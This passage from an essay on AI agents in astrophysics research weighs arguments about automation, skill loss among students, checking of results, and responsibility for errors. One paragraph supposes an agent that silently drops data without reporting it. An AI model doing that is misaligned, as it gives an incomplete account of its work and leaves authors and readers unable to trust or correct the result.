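Hogg claims that almost nothing practical depends on the results of astrophysics, except in the search for asteroids that could hit Earth. A drug may fail if biologists are wrong about how two proteins interact, but nothing fails if the universe is 13.79 billion years old instead of 13.77. He concludes that the short-term results matter less than the people who produce them, so a research group should give a student a task because the student will benefit from it, and never merely because someone has to do it.

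He also claims that astronomers don't do astrophysics to learn the answers. Anyone who can earn a PhD in it, he reasons, could make more money elsewhere and pay a team to find the answers faster, so those who stay must want to do the work themselves. This is the weakest step in his argument because, just as a climber who turns down a helicopter still wants to reach the top, astronomers can enjoy the work and care about the answer too.

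Hogg rejects two extreme policies. Under the first, which he calls "let-them-cook", language models would plan, carry out and write up most of astrophysics. He estimates that a model can finish a project about 100,000 times faster than people can, and that US astronomers have enough computers to run about 10,000 copies. Together, the copies could produce papers about a billion times faster than one person. Astronomers could not keep up with their duty to read and cite relevant work. No one would become an astrophysicist either, because people learn the subject only by doing new research.

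His other extreme, "ban-and-punish", would outlaw the models for all but menial tasks. Astronomers would have to spend much of their time policing each other, and the ban would restrict academic freedom and waste research money.

The factor of 100,000 applies only to papers that nobody checks. Schwartz, who supervised Claude closely, estimated that he would have needed about 6 to 11 times as long without it. If a person had to check every paper properly, the flood of papers would be far smaller, though journals would have trouble enforcing that requirement.

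Hogg doubts that he can find a good middle way, but he passes on two suggestions from colleagues. One is to ask a model only for the kind of help one would ask of a colleague who isn't a coauthor, so an astronomer could ask it to speed up some code but not to write it. The other is not to ask people to read something that took far less time to write than it takes to read. CLAX-PT and *spectroxide* would both go against the first suggestion.

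### Reaching the truth faster

Cecilia Garraffo disagrees with Hogg about the answers. Sokol asked her about a photographic plate from 1934 on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert had marked 431 galaxies at the centre of the Coma Cluster. Seyfert's work helped astronomers calculate the cluster's mass, which supported an early proposal that the cluster contained dark matter. Sokol asked what would happen if people no longer made such discoveries. Garraffo replied that the work had clearly also been tedious, and that astronomers should use any tool that reaches the truth faster and better. She said it would be "very narcissistic, in a way" to hide the truth so that people can feel they discovered it.

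But she doesn't want to hand over everything. Ideally, she told Sokol, the models would become good enough to solve hard problems like her rotating black hole and then stop improving. People would still choose the questions and work out what the answers mean. Astronomers don't control the companies that build the models, however, so it's unclear how they could stop progress at that point.

The strongest case for her view is the spiral-arm problem that Alyssa Goodman's group had failed to solve for years and ChatGPT resolved in minutes. The group now plans several papers on the resulting map of the arms' motion, which Goodman considers about 100 times better than any earlier one. If the map is right, it would be hard to argue that the group should have gone without ChatGPT's help. The astronomers also posed the problem and will interpret the map, which are the parts of the work that Garraffo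 wants people to keep.

Sokol doesn't describe any check of the result, though. A mistake could leave some of our own Galaxy's motion in the map, and the map might still look convincing. The group could check for this with an injection test, simulating a galaxy whose arms move in a known way, adding the effects of our own Galaxy and seeing whether the method recovers the arms' motion. This is also only one success, and people are more likely to tell a visiting journalist about a breakthrough than about useless output. The same kind of tool failed on Garraffo's own problem.

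Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, who developed Denario, write that literature searches, debugging and writing take up much of the months or years it takes to produce a paper. They argue that an agent could explore many ideas quickly and superficially, including risky ones that researchers would avoid for the sake of their careers, and that people could then study the best ones in depth. They state that their goal is "not to automate science". David Hogg nevertheless describes let-them-cook as their explicit proposal. That is unfair to the paper, though the remark about graduate students at the talk shows why he was worried.

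How much time Denario saves depends on how long people spend reading its output. In the Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario*, the developers report that about 10% of the output from hundreds of runs yielded an interesting question or finding. If an expert needs an hour to judge each output, finding one good lead takes about ten hours, plus the time to check it properly. That may still be worthwhile for an idea from an unfamiliar field.

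### Calculation and interpretation

In *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, Natalie Hogg (2026) objects only to using agents to interpret scientific results, which she thinks they should never do. Hogg, a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, once favoured a ban. She then used agents almost daily for eight months, partly because she was afraid of falling behind. She found that they usually did chores such as debugging faster than she could, and she accepts that use.

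She argues that a number alone is not research. If an astronomer posted only a value for the Hubble constant and its error bar, nobody would accept it as a contribution, because someone has to relate the value to other measurements and explain what it means. Astronomers can delegate a calculation because they can verify the answer, but an interpretation has no correct answer to compare it with. They therefore can't honestly take responsibility for an agent's interpretation unless they are able to judge it, in which case they should do the interpreting themselves. She predicts that papers without human interpretation will gradually make the literature untrustworthy, a process she calls "deliteration".

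The point about people who can't judge the output is convincing, but the one about people who can is less so. A supervisor who could interpret a student's result may still let the student interpret it first and then question the interpretation. Natalie Hogg herself says that questioning an interpretation is a form of interpreting, so a person who does this seriously with an agent's draft is still doing research. David Hogg considered a related argument, that only a human author can give a text meaning. He found it appealing but rejected it because he thinks meaning comes almost entirely from the reader.

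A bigger problem with Natalie Hogg's position is where she draws the line between calculation and interpretation. Calculations in astronomy are often hard to verify, as with the tuned 0.27 in CLAX-PT, and involve many interpretive choices. The twelve analyses of old stars near the Galactic centre differed in which stars they included and whether they corrected the parallaxes. Each choice was a judgement about what the data mean, though it was written as code, so an astronomer who delegated only the calculation would have delegated those judgements too. Hogg wants journals to make authors declare that they did all the interpretation themselves, and such a declaration would have to cover these choices.

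### Does routine work build judgement?

Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about astronomers than about the literature. In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), a post on the blog Ergosphere, he imagines two PhD students who each spend a year on a project. Alice reads the papers, gets confused and debugs her own code. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Both publish a sound paper, and their supervisor notices no difference in the weekly meetings. But only Alice can write a likelihood from scratch or tell from a plot that the normalisation is wrong.

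Alice and Bob are invented, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. Karamanis's real example is Schwartz, who caught many of Claude's errors because he had done similar calculations by hand for years. Karamanis argues that if Bob had been supervising, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because someone will still have to know which checks to demand. Jaffe makes a similar point in *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*. He was delighted to hand the programming over to Claude, but he writes that the project only worked because he had decades of experience with such problems.

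These cases show that experience helps, but they don't show that students can gain it only through routine work. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* argues that programming now takes up so much of a particle physics student's time that it distracts from the physics. If agents wrote the code, students could spend more time learning to ask good questions and to judge whether a result is trustworthy, though they would still have to understand and validate the code. Karamanis would reply that nobody can tell in advance which struggles will be useful, because a student may realise only years later which afternoon of debugging taught them something.

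The two sides cite the same fact for opposite purposes. In University of Cambridge's *How can we … use LLMs to understand whether disease research happens* (2025), a researcher who builds agents notes that PhD students typically need several years to learn the software for simulating the universe and comparing the results with telescope data. The researcher presents this as a reason to automate the work, whereas Karamanis sees those years as the training itself.

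In *Large language models are not the problem*, Peiris (2026) is less worried. Peiris thinks that any work a model can replace, such as running an existing pipeline on new data, was scientifically thin to begin with. That is a fair criticism of established researchers, but beginners often do this kind of work. Peiris acknowledges that people can learn some skills only by doing it, and asks whether they are learning from it or merely carrying it out.

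### Evidence of lost skills

Most of what astronomers have written about skill loss is prediction. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that if young researchers never build their own skills, science could disappear in 50 years "because nobody will know how to do anything". He had just used Claude to write a relativity textbook in about two hours and was checking it for errors.

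The observations come mainly from teaching. In *The AI crisis for teaching*, Scott (2026) describes a homework problem in which students had to find the most likely position of a gravitational lens between us and a distant source. In the simplest case, the probability is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the lens's distance as a fraction of the source's distance, so the answer is 1/2. One student asked online why they kept getting 2/3. Scott put the problem to ChatGPT, which confidently gave 2/3 and made at least one mistake in the algebra. An extra factor of x would move the peak to 2/3. He concluded that the student had copied the answer and then put more effort into asking about it than into doing the calculation.

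This happened in the early days of language models, and a current model would probably get the problem right. That would make the copying harder to notice, but the student would learn no more from it. The story doesn't show that students have become less able, though. Scott says some students used to read the model solutions, convince themselves they understood them, and then get completely lost in the exam. He now grades homework only on participation and relies more on exams and device-free quizzes.

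*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* describes a graduate class in which all seven students finished a draft paper with new results, but none of the drafts was ready to submit. One student said that working with a model had made them think more critically about their questions. Another learned little directly from the models and got the essential knowledge from reading papers. The students generally felt that the models took away from the experience of thinking about their research. Nobody tested what the students could do without a model afterwards, and the class had no comparison group.

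A better test would randomly assign new students to do their first project with or without an agent. All the students would then search an unfamiliar analysis for planted errors without an agent. The projects would have to last long enough for students to build experience, since Karamanis's argument is about years of training and a few weeks might show no difference.

### Fewer people who can check

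Skill loss matters for reliability as well as for careers, because an astronomer who never learned to do an analysis will struggle to check one. Suppose 100 astronomers can check a certain kind of analysis, and each has time for five thorough checks a year. Together they can check 500 papers a year. If agents raise the number of papers from 500 to 1,000 a year, and the number of capable astronomers halves over a generation, the remaining 50 can check only a quarter of the papers.

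Agents could also make checking faster. If each astronomer could check four times as many papers, every paper would once again be checked. This is plausible for some tests, since Claude ran them far faster than a student would, but only after Schwartz had told it which ones to run. AI reviewers may take over more of the checking as they improve, although they can share the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. Losing human skills would therefore probably do the most damage in new kinds of analysis, where there is no reference code or published answer and someone needs a sense of what the result should look like.

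Experience is no guarantee either, as the case of Sutter's cosmic voids shows. Still, learning to do the work before using agents seems important. Karamanis writes that his colleagues use agents successfully because they learned in that order and can explain every choice in their code. A research group could have students do each kind of analysis once themselves before they delegate it.

Students who do this may publish less than those who don't, and jobs often go to people with more papers. Karamanis, Peiris and Natalie Hogg all blame this pressure to publish. Peiris wants hiring committees to value quality over quantity, and Hogg wants contracts of at least four or five years for PhD students and postdocs. Both changes would make it easier for students to take their time, and would be worthwhile even if the fears about skill loss are exaggerated.

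Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, expects agents to end this pressure. Rao assumes that most astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. If so, agents will take over the routine papers, publication counts will become meaningless and astronomers will return to harder questions. Rao calls both assumptions extreme and the evidence for them anecdotal. Rao also predicts that postdoc jobs will most likely disappear, and that people will be trained after they are hired as astrophysicists. Employers would then have to hire people who had not yet shown they could do research, and pay for years of training that might seem unnecessary given what agents can produce.

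### Who answers for an error?

Suppose an agent drops some data without reporting it, a student submits the paper, and the supervisor approves it. The student didn't make the choice, the supervisor didn't know about it, and the company behind the model never saw the paper. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning something has gone wrong but nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

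Journal rules leave responsibility with the human authors. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) cites guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which reasons that an AI can't bear ethical or legal responsibility. David Hogg adds that readers may later ask why the authors did something, and a language model doesn't remember, so it can only reconstruct a reason. He contrasts language models with astropy, a software library used by many astronomers, whose named authors stand behind their code and have reputations to lose.

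Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, says human authors must oversee the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents did, and respond when other scientists or the public raise concerns. Pennock also objects to calling the agents "scientists". Several of Denario's developers use the term in the title of *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which argues for developing such systems within reformed institutions.

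Making authors responsible doesn't ensure that they can answer the questions. Peiris proposes a stricter standard, that authors should be able to explain and defend any analysis in their paper, whatever tools they used. Bob would fail it, but so would most members of a large collaboration, because nobody in the Dark Energy Survey can defend every step from the camera images to the cosmological results. As David Hogg points out, astronomers can't test everything themselves and have to trust their coauthors and their software. A more workable rule would require that, for each step, at least one author can defend it. A paper would fail this rule if an agent did a step that nobody studied.

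A research team can also answer for an error without being to blame for it. It's hard to say who was at fault for the dust-law error in the SNANA software, but the Dark Energy Survey team still corrected its results and explained what had changed.

*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper about autonomous discovery in cosmology, includes a smaller correction. Its acknowledgements thank "ACTors", presumably members of the Atacama Cosmology Telescope collaboration, for pointing out "an unfortunate framing" of AI-generated results in the first version. The correction happened because people who knew the data read the paper and its human authors responded.

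The role of the companies that make the models is less clear. David Hogg writes that Anthropic takes no responsibility for Claude's work and never will. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues ask, without answering, what guarantees such companies should give. A company can't vouch for a particular supernova fit, but it could publish each model's known faults, as telescope teams do for their cameras. Authors could then check whether any of those faults had affected their results.
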